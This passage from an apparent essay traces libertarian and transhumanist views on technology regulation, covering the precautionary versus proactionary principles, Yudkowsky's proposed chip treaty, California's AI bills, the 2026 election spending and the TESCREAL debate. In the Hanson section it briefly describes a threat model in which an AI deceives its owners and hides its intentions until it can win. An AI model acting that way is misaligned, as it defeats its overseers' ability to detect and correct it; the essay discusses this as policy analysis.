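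Barlow's two reasons were that governments rule by physical force, which can't reach a place without bodies, and that people online already kept order through "unwritten codes". He called cyberspace an act of nature that grows through collective action, which sounds much like Max More's spontaneous order. But the thinkers he names are Jefferson, Mill and Madison, so he could have reached this view without More or Hayek.

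Barlow also conceded that internet users would keep accepting the government's "rule over our bodies". His argument covers speech and is much weaker for software that can cause physical harm. Instructions for making a virus are only text, but the virus makes people ill. Barlow might still have objected to censoring the instructions, since he thought nobody could separate harmful speech from the rest.

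The government helped the internet more than he expected. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material in 1997. Another part of the same law, known as Section 230, still protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

The Extropians' complaint about the FDA went further because it concerned people's bodies. More wanted to abolish the agency, and Yudkowsky was still using it as an example of deadly caution in 2008. Other libertarians made much the same complaint, and Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* objects that dying cancer patients had to wait for the FDA's permission to try new drugs. Someone who dislikes the FDA could have picked up that opinion almost anywhere in American libertarianism.

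### Three rules for new technology

More turned his complaint into a general rule in 2004, after an online summit whose keynote participants included Ray Kurzweil and Chris Peterson of the Foresight Institute. *The Proactionary Principle* responds to the precautionary principle and quotes a strong version of it from the Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists and scientists wrote in 1998 (More gives the year as 1999).

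Adam Thierer defends a rule similar to More's. His *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking officials first.

| Question | Precautionary principle (Wingspread) | Proactionary principle | Permissionless innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their case? | Whoever proposes the activity | Whoever proposes a restriction | Whoever proposes a restriction |
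| What justifies a restriction? | A threat to health or the environment, even without proof of cause and effect | An impact that is both probable and severe, judged by the available science | A compelling case that the invention will do serious harm |
| Do lost benefits count? | Not mentioned | Yes, along with the risks of any substitute | Yes, in a formal comparison of costs and benefits |
| Which harms matter most? | No ranking | Harms to people, and harms that are immediate, more certain or irreversible | Harms that are probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic |
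| What should people do about ordinary harm? | Take precautions in advance | Compensate for it or repair it where possible | Adapt, educate people and enforce existing law |

Max More objects that people who use the precautionary principle assume the worst about a technology but assume that restricting it does no harm. His objection is fair to the Wingspread text, which doesn't mention the possible downsides of a restriction. It is less fair to the Rio Declaration of 1992, which he also quotes. That declaration covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls for "cost-effective measures", so it already contains part of what he wanted to add.

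Neither More nor Thierer rules out regulation. More had softened the wording of the proactionary principle by November 2005, when he asked the Extropians for comments on a version in which the freedom to innovate implies "responsibilities" (More, 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*). In a later article in a Terasem journal, he wrote that regulators, "if involved", should use the principle. Thierer accepts that governments should restrict uranium and bazookas, and suggests an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst cases.

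The similarity between the two rules may come from a shared source rather than a direct connection, since Thierer opens his book with a quotation from Hayek, an economist who had also influenced More. The idea of permissionless innovation is also imprecise. *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) points out that its supporters, like supporters of precaution, face the problem that people have never agreed on what counts as technological harm.

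### A model that could help design a pathogen

Suppose a company has built an AI model for biologists and is deciding whether to publish its weights. Publication would speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives a year. It would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or an average of 10,000 deaths a year. These figures are invented to show where the three rules differ.

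Under the Wingspread rule, the company may not publish, regardless of the 5,000 lives. It would have to show that the model is safe, and it can't prove that no stranger will ever misuse it.

The proactionary principle doesn't clearly favour either choice. Max More wants measures with a high expected value, and on these figures a restriction prevents more deaths than it causes. But he would consider restrictions only when a harm has "significant probability", and 1 in 10,000 may not qualify. Under his ranking, the irreversibility of a pandemic is a reason to hold the model back, but the medical benefits are more immediate and certain, which is a reason to publish it.

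The case also meets only some of Thierer's criteria. The harm would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic, but it isn't highly probable and nobody knows when it would happen. Thierer doesn't say how many of the criteria a case must meet. He accepts restrictions on uranium even though hardly anyone who owned it would build a bomb with it, which suggests that he should accept a restriction here too.

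The company could also keep the weights and let people use the model on its own servers, where it can check who they are and refuse dangerous requests. Suppose this preserves 90 percent of the benefit and removes 95 percent of the risk. It would save 4,500 lives a year and cause 500 deaths, a net gain of 4,000 lives, whereas publishing the weights would cause 5,000 more deaths than it prevents. Supporters of each of the three rules could probably accept this, except those who read Wingspread very strictly.

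If the chance of a pandemic is one in a million, publishing causes 100 deaths a year on average and is the best choice. The case is harder when experts can't tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in 10,000, because the answer then depends on who has to prove their case. More and Thierer would let the company publish, and a supporter of precaution would not. A good reason to start with the servers is that the company can publish the weights later but can never take them back.

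### How people who distrusted the state came to want its help

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that trial and error fails when one mistake could kill everyone. In a March 2023 essay, "Kelly Bets on Civilization", Scott Alexander explained why this needn't change a person's view of other technologies. He thinks technology is a great bet and that people who fought nuclear power did a lot of harm, but he argues that a sensible gambler never stakes everything, however good the bet.

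Alexander treats most inventions as partial bets and superintelligence as a bet of everything. The difference is like that between two ways of betting on a coin that comes up heads 75 percent of the time and doubles the stake when it does. Betting everything gives the highest average winnings on each toss, but a gambler who does this ten times has only about a 6 percent chance of having any money left, because a single tail ruins her. If she bets half her money each time, she can never lose it all, and her money typically grows by about 14 percent a toss.

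The comparison with betting leaves out the risk of delaying AI. A civilisation without advanced AI might still destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so delay is also dangerous if AI would help prevent that. The comparison also assumes that AI could cause a total loss, which accelerationists dispute.

Other rationalists also treat AI as an exception. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants faster progress in housing, energy and medicine, founded a think tank that campaigns against the Jones Act, a law that limits shipping between American ports to American ships, but he has also written long defences of AI regulation. Yudkowsky likewise favours faster progress in most technologies other than AI.

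This position is less of a break with libertarianism than it may seem. Most libertarians who accept a state want it to protect people from harm by others. A patient who takes an untested drug risks her own life, whereas a company that builds a dangerous superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to that risk. Ordinary lawsuits can't deal with a risk of extinction, because no one would be left to bring them. An anarchist could still object that the state may do more damage than the company.

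### Yudkowsky's treaty

Yudkowsky first made his proposal widely known in *Time* magazine in March 2023, and he and Soares developed it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.
2. A ban in one country would therefore not save even that country.
3. Training a powerful model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could find and count them.
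4. The major powers should agree to put such chips under international monitoring and forbid large unmonitored collections. The book suggests a limit of about eight of the best chips of 2024.
5. The agreement must also stop research into more efficient ways of training AI, because such research would make a small number of chips dangerous.
6. If a country builds a forbidden data centre and ignores warnings, the others must be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

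In 2003, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name an enforceable rule. A limit on chips is that kind of rule, but it became practical only because AI came to depend on hardware from very few factories.

A rough calculation shows why the paper proposes restricting research as well. Eight of those chips, running for a year at realistic efficiency, can perform about 10^23 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, so eight chips would need about 200 years. But if better methods keep cutting the necessary computing to a third every year, as they have recently, then after five years the same eight chips could train a similar model in under a year. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller computers, or governments would have to suppress the research.

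The case for bombing a data centre depends on the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. Suppose the bombing has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, for an average of 100 million deaths. If letting the data centre run has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the average is 800 million, so bombing is less bad. If that chance is below 1.25 percent, bombing is worse. The comparison also assumes that the attack would end the danger, when it might only persuade the other country to build its next data centre underground.

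### Replies from Hanson, More and Thierer

Robin Hanson disputes the first step because he thinks Yudkowsky's disaster requires many separate things to go wrong. An AI would have to improve itself suddenly, across many kinds of task, while its owners fail to notice that its goals have changed and that it has begun to deceive them. If there were eight such conditions, each with an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all eight being met would be about 0.4 percent. Yudkowsky can reply that the conditions aren't independent, since an AI able to improve itself quickly would probably also be good at deceiving its owners.

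Hanson's alternative is closer to ordinary law. In a 2023 post called "Foom Liability", he proposed that the owner of an AI that does some harm should pay extra if the incident resembled the beginning of such a disaster:

damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm, and N is the number of his eight warning signs that contributed to it. Regulators would choose M, a fixed amount, and F, a multiplier greater than one. If M is zero and F is four, an AI that does $1 million of damage would cost its owner $64 million if three of the signs contributed. Companies would have a reason to watch for trouble early, but wouldn't need anyone's permission to build. The plan works only if small accidents come before the large one. Yudkowsky fears they may not, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would hide its intentions until it could win.

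More's best reply is the fifth clause of his principle, which requires anyone proposing a restriction to count the opportunities it destroys and its follow-on effects. A treaty against advanced AI has no obvious end date, and people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. More thinks the risks of stagnation are "at least as real" as those of progress. His third clause, which puts "known and proven threats" ahead of hypothetical ones, is a weaker reply because human extinction will always be hypothetical until it is too late to prevent.

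Thierer objects that the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe. In his 2016 book, he quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who warned against preventing one disaster with steps that "create catastrophic risks of their own". In a 2023 paper for the R Street Institute, he applied this warning to Yudkowsky, arguing that worldwide control of computing would need enormous surveillance and that an attack on a foreign data centre could start a war. This is the hardest of the three replies for Yudkowsky to answer, because it doesn't depend on AI being safe. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 5 percent could still decide the treaty is too risky if she thinks it would probably fail.

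### Peter Thiel and the fear of world government

Peter Thiel, once an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute, gave a more dramatic version of this objection in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The lectures were about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. Journalists later published extracts from recordings.

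Thiel argued that people have understandable reasons to fear nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Because no single country can remove these dangers, he said, fear will tempt people to accept a global authority that promises "peace and safety", a biblical phrase. He expects such an authority to stop science and become a tyranny. He said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but today would be someone who wants to halt science. His examples of people pushing toward a halt included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

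This deserves a serious answer as a warning about power. Bostrom has written about a worldwide authority that could prevent dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky's inspectors might need more power as smaller computers became dangerous. The treaty also conflicts with the libertarian hope of exit, which Thiel supported when he gave money for settlements at sea. A treaty covering the whole planet would leave its opponents nowhere to go, whereas people who dislike a Californian law can move to Texas.

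But Thiel's argument doesn't show that the danger from AI is small, since a tyrant could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. Governments have also accepted nuclear plant inspections for decades without forming a world government. Critics add that Thiel is in a weak position to complain about surveillance because he co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data about people.

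### What technology founders wanted in 2017

The best survey of technology founders suggests that dislike of regulation goes well beyond libertarians. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They approached 4,245 people in the last week of February 2017, and 691 replied. They then excluded anyone who neither lived in the United States nor was a US citizen, which left 603 people, most of them millionaires.

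These founders were liberal on taxes and welfare. Eighty-two percent supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 76 percent wanted to raise taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 percent had supported Donald Trump. But 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74 percent wanted labour unions to have less influence, and 70 percent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company.

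Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose between four combinations of policies, and compared the founders with political donors:

| Preferred policy | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight regulation, and taxes on the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| No tight regulation, but taxes on the wealthy for social programmes | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
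| Tight regulation, without such taxes | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

The founders' opposition to regulation went beyond protecting their own industry. The researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise prices when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 percent said it was fair for Uber and 96 percent said it was fair for florists. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought it was unfair for florists. Computer science students at Stanford, who had no companies to protect yet, also liked regulation less than biology students did.

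Only 23.5 percent of the founders agreed that government should do nothing except provide defence and police. They therefore differ from Extropians like Bell, who wanted hardly any state, and fit Turner's description of entrepreneurs who only want the state out of their way.

The researchers had expected founders to be tolerant on social questions partly because historians trace the industry to the counterculture. The founders were tolerant, but a 2017 survey of their opinions can't show where those opinions came from. A well-educated person who likes new ideas might hold the same views without having been influenced by Stewart Brand. The survey is also old, its response rate was 16 percent, and it under-represents companies that failed. The researchers didn't ask whether AI might kill everyone, so the survey can't show how many founders would have made an exception for that risk.

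### Who fought for and against California's laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first big test of what each camp would do. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued them if their models caused a disaster.

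The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to drop most penalties for bad safety practices that had not yet harmed anyone. After they amended the bill, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The most safety-minded of the large companies therefore also preferred, at least partly, liability after harm occurred to supervision in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it singled out large models even though small ones could be dangerous too.

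Wiener then introduced a milder bill, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who reveal dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they already followed European or federal rules, and Andreessen Horowitz criticised the bill.

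The law doesn't require anyone to stop building a model or ask for permission, so it is much closer to Thierer's position than to Yudkowsky's. The lobbying over such a modest law suggests that some investors objected to almost any binding state rule. Opponents accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. That may be true of some laws, but the strictest duties in SB 53 fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so they apply to Anthropic and not to most start-ups.

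### Federal pre-emption

After losing some fights in the states, companies and investors asked Congress to override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

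In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise under which states would stop regulating AI development for three years and the largest developers would be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

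| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Dead since the governor's veto in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Rejected by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Presidential order against state AI laws | Still in dispute |
| Obernolte and Trahan's three-year freeze | Not law |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In late October, the court fight over Colorado's AI law was still going on, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

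Federal pre-emption of state laws is an odd cause for people who distrust central power. Thierer describes how innovators move between countries in search of friendlier rules, and different state laws give them similar choices at home. Supporters of pre-emption can answer that a company releases the same model in all fifty states, so the strictest state may in practice set the rules for everyone. That is a reasonable argument for one national rule, but a poor one for blocking state laws while Congress has nothing to put in their place.

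Many in the safety movement also defend the states for a practical reason, which is that the states have been willing to act. A movement that wants a global treaty can hardly believe that each state should decide for itself.

### What companies promised and did

AI companies also have voluntary safety policies, much like the Foresight Guidelines. Anthropic published the first important one in September 2023, promising to pause training if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

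These policies have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model on its own servers with stricter safeguards. Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself, as a supporter of precaution would want, but still made the model available to the public.

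But companies can also change the policies. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its leaders argued that stopping would not help anyone if others carried on.

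They may be right, since a careful company that stops only loses its customers to its rivals. But this is also the best argument for a law. If competition makes even a company founded by people worried about AI give up its strictest promise, voluntary rules are unlikely to hold when keeping them means losing a lot of money. The market rewarded dropping the promise in this case, though Hayek's followers can fairly say that markets also reward useful discoveries.

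### The 2026 elections

Both camps then tried to get sympathetic lawmakers elected through super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited money on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has had significant backing from Anthropic. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs spent $79 million altogether on 68 seats, most of it before November.

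The industry's super PACs aimed partly to frighten other politicians. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes them as trying to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest models. In his Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, puts the combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, and quotes Bores as saying the money helped "elevate the issue of AI".

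Leading the Future became more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its biggest risk was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

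White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, also counts spending by cryptocurrency companies. The side that the AI and cryptocurrency industries supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The results were bad for accelerationists, but they weren't a clear victory for the safety movement. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. Many voters were also angry about data centres, which people can oppose because of their electricity bills without having heard of Yudkowsky or More. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks this anger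 helped the Democrats win Congress.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that states will keep making different rules, but says the new Congress could also bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto what Congress passes, and a law modeled on SB 53 would be far more likely than anything like Yudkowsky's treaty.

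## One ideology, one split or separate traditions?

The two camps spent millions of dollars against each other in the 2026 elections, yet some critics think they belong to a single movement. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's harm to marginalised groups, and the philosopher Émile Torres named it TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern Cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

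Henry Farrell sees two rival sects that both grew out of Vernor Vinge's essay on the Singularity. Much of the fear of AI may have come from people who had little to do with California.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any mental task. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they studied the writings of leading members, press investigations into who had funded whom, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has six main steps:

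1. From the late nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human "stock" by controlling who had children.
2. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Transhumanists kept the aim of improving humanity but hoped to do it with technology.
3. The other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism, and many of the same people and donors appear in several of them.
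4. All seven share the expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or extinction.
5. Many members also share the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence.
6. These beliefs drive the race to build AGI, which harms many of the groups that eugenicists harmed.

Some leaders belonged to several of these movements. Yudkowsky has been an Extropian, a Singularitarian and a rationalist, and Bostrom went from the Extropians list to co-founding the World Transhumanist Association and inspiring much of longtermism. This overlap doesn't show that their followers agreed with them, and in the surveys many readers of rationalist blogs did not share the fear of AI.

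Evidence about money is also plentiful. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is sympathetic to the thesis, lists Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI and $500 million that Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency companies invested in Anthropic, so people who feared AI clearly helped to pay for it. But Microsoft put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and an ordinary wish for profit explains that well enough. Early donors may still matter more than their share suggests, because a young organisation has to survive long enough to attract a large investor. The list also misleadingly puts a $5.16 million grant under Elon Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

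The link to eugenics is harder to establish. Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism counts Huxley among its forerunners, so at least one leading transhumanist accepted the connection. But people often identify their forerunners only after they have formed their views. Max More's early essay on transhumanist politics relied on Hayek. To show descent from eugenics, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that early transhumanists relied similarly on Huxley or on Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883.

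The politics are also very different. From 1909 to 1979, California's government sterilised people it considered unfit, whereas More wanted parents to choose their children's genes without government control. Gebru and Torres call the newer ideas a "second wave" of eugenics that works through personal choice. If eugenics can be either compulsory or voluntary, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their claim.

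The evidence about attitudes is more direct. Torres found messages on the Extropians list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and others in which members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. Globaia also quotes Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100. These examples show that such views existed close to the centre of the movements, but not how common they were among the thousands of people who joined later.

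*Whose Safety?* found that only eight of the 2,182 AI safety papers it identified mention race, and none is mainly about race. It uses the thesis to explain this gap, attributing it partly to the movement's intellectual roots. But the paper's method also lowers the number, because a language model put each paper in exactly one category and the definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination. A paper about a racist algorithm would normally have gone into the ethics category, even if its authors cared about safety.

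Gebru and Torres make another argument that does not depend on ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against its intended use, but a system meant to do everything has no specific use to test against. In 2022 Meta advertised a model called Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do other tasks. It withdrew the public demo after three days because users had made the model produce convincing nonsense. A developer can partly answer this objection by testing a general model on the most dangerous uses, as Anthropic did with biological weapons, but it can't test uses that nobody has thought of.

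### The objections

Brennan accepts part of the thesis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to build AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants can spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan thinks a name for the shared assumptions would help confused outsiders.

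Brennan objects that Torres treats people who take part in the same conversation as if they shared every belief in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan also objects that Torres treats strange thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye, as evidence of what people would do. Philosophers discuss many repugnant cases of this kind and rarely act on them. Brennan's list of what the supposed TESCREALists have done includes raising money, advising governments and learning how to talk to journalists, as most political movements do.

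Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in adding that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Two people who agree on how risky AI is can still disagree about how long to delay it, because only one of them counts people who haven't been born.

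The thesis is weakest at explaining people who want to stop AGI development. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres says the movement's philosophy requires humanity to build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control. That describes some founders of AI companies fairly well, but Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky is a transhumanist and Torres is one of transhumanism's fiercest critics, yet they want much the same policy for now, which suggests that a person's intellectual ancestry is a poor guide to what they will support. Brennan adds that Torres does not explain how to enforce a moratorium without some threat of force, the part of Yudkowsky's plan that Torres condemns.

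In an interview with Mindplex, Torres recalls criticising transhumanism in the mid-2000s and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist". This inside experience makes Torres a useful witness to what members said and read, though people who leave a movement often have strong feelings about it. According to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023), Andreessen's Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList". This is less useful evidence, because he may have been joking and could only adopt the label after his critics had invented it.

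James Hughes, the sociologist who reported the 2002 poll of Extropians, attacked the TESCREAL idea with the computer scientist Eli Sennesh in an essay called "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They were still criticising the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*. Hughes's own views are evidence against a uniform movement, since he has spent decades arguing for a transhumanism with a strong welfare state. But "conspiracy theory" is a poor description of Gebru and Torres's work, because they name real people who belonged to several real groups, and that overlap doesn't require a conspiracy.

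*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method against the critics. It claims that their talk of a secular religion echoes theological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century. The resemblance may be real, but the argument has the same problem as the claim about eugenics, because critics could have made a comparison to religion without reading any theology.

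Bristow and colleagues report that researchers in AI ethics have a different explanation. These researchers suspect that members of an elite worry about extinction because hardly any other harm from AI would affect them. This would explain why the fear appeals to rich donors with no interest in Huxley. It is less convincing for the many people who worry about AI and also give money to prevent malaria.

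### Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*

The science journalist Adam Becker also groups the camps together in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He says they share an ideology of technological salvation. In his account, it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, is good for the industry's profits and promises an escape from ordinary limits, including death.

Becker, a scientist, also doubts that the promised future is possible, an objection Gebru and Torres don't make. For example, he criticises the hope of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that humanity can keep growing by moving into space. The arithmetic supports him. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, people would need the entire output of the Sun in about a thousand years, so moving into space would postpone the end of growth for a surprisingly short time.

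Brennan's criticism of Torres appeared before this book but applies to it too, since people can share a hope for space colonies and still disagree about what to do next year. Becker's arguments from physics also weaken the accelerationist case much more than the safety case. Andreessen's argument depends on continued growth, and Verdon measures civilisation by its use of energy. Yudkowsky's fear requires only a machine that is better than people at research and planning, and no known law of physics rules one out. Becker doubts that such a machine is close, but AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. He may be right that the belief in superintelligence is comforting and profitable, but that would not make it false.

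### Farrell's rival sects

Farrell's essay *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published by *The Economist* in 2023, begins with the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress under a 21-member "Council of Newton". Hayek later described with some pleasure how this "religion of the engineers" broke up into feuding sects. Farrell thinks the engineers of AI have done the same.

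In Farrell's account, both sects are accidental products of science fiction. Vinge wrote that the Singularity might turn out well or badly. Kurzweil expected it to make people immortal, and Yudkowsky came to expect it to kill them. Rationalists then spread this fear to the founders of OpenAI, while investors who resented it produced their own creed. Farrell counts 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto.

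Vinge's influence on Yudkowsky is well documented, because Yudkowsky acknowledged it at the time. The evidence linking Vinge to the accelerationists is weaker, since Verdon and bayeslord took their "technocapital singularity" from Nick Land, and Andreessen didn't list Vinge among his "patron saints". Vinge also can't have started the argument, since Drexler had published his warning about replicators and AI seven years earlier.

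The comparison with religion highlights real similarities, such as the sense that the end is near. But some disagreements about AI, unlike those about heaven, involve predictions for particular dates, so people can check who was right. Farrell also complains, more practically, that the quarrel takes attention from everyone else. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, the main event dealt with extinction and AI's great promise, while a series of side events called the "AI Fringe" covered other subjects. Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology expert, organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" to discuss communities, transparency and power.

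In *AI as Social Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop the complaint and offer an alternative. They call it "a scandal" that a dream from the 1990s still shapes the debate, since the dream is at least twenty years older than the language models people now apply it to. They think the real Singularity began with the Industrial Revolution, which changed life beyond recognition without any superhuman mind.

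Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each helps people cope with a world too complicated for anyone to understand, by discarding most of the detail. A price reduces everything that affects the supply of bread to one number, and a census reduces a town to a page of figures. A language model condenses an enormous body of writing in the same way, so its users are dealing indirectly with all the people who wrote the text. Farrell and Shalizi take the point about prices from Hayek, as Max More did, but they treat governments as well as markets as ways of using scattered knowledge.

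This approach identifies dangers that the idea of the Singularity tends to obscure. A model trained to do well on average may do badly, without any sign of error, for a small group of people who rarely appear in its data. But an idea isn't wrong just because it came from science fiction, so Farrell and Shalizi also need their separate claim that it is a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Companies now give models goals to pursue for hours at a time, and if such a model causes harm along the way, it matters little whether it had motives of its own.

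### Roots outside the network

Several people warned about intelligent machines long before the Extropians existed. In 1960 Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener was also one of the New Communalists' favourite authors, so the Whole Earth network and AI safety researchers drew on him independently.

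I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 note about himself, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. He went from wanting the machine to fearing it a few years before Yudkowsky did, which shows that someone could make this change without being involved with the Extropians.

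The hope of remaking humanity also has a socialist history. In 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that many children would one day develop outside the womb. In 1929 the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people living in space and replacing most of their bodies with machinery. Their books, published about sixty years before More and Bell founded *Extropy*, count against the idea that transhumanism is naturally libertarian.

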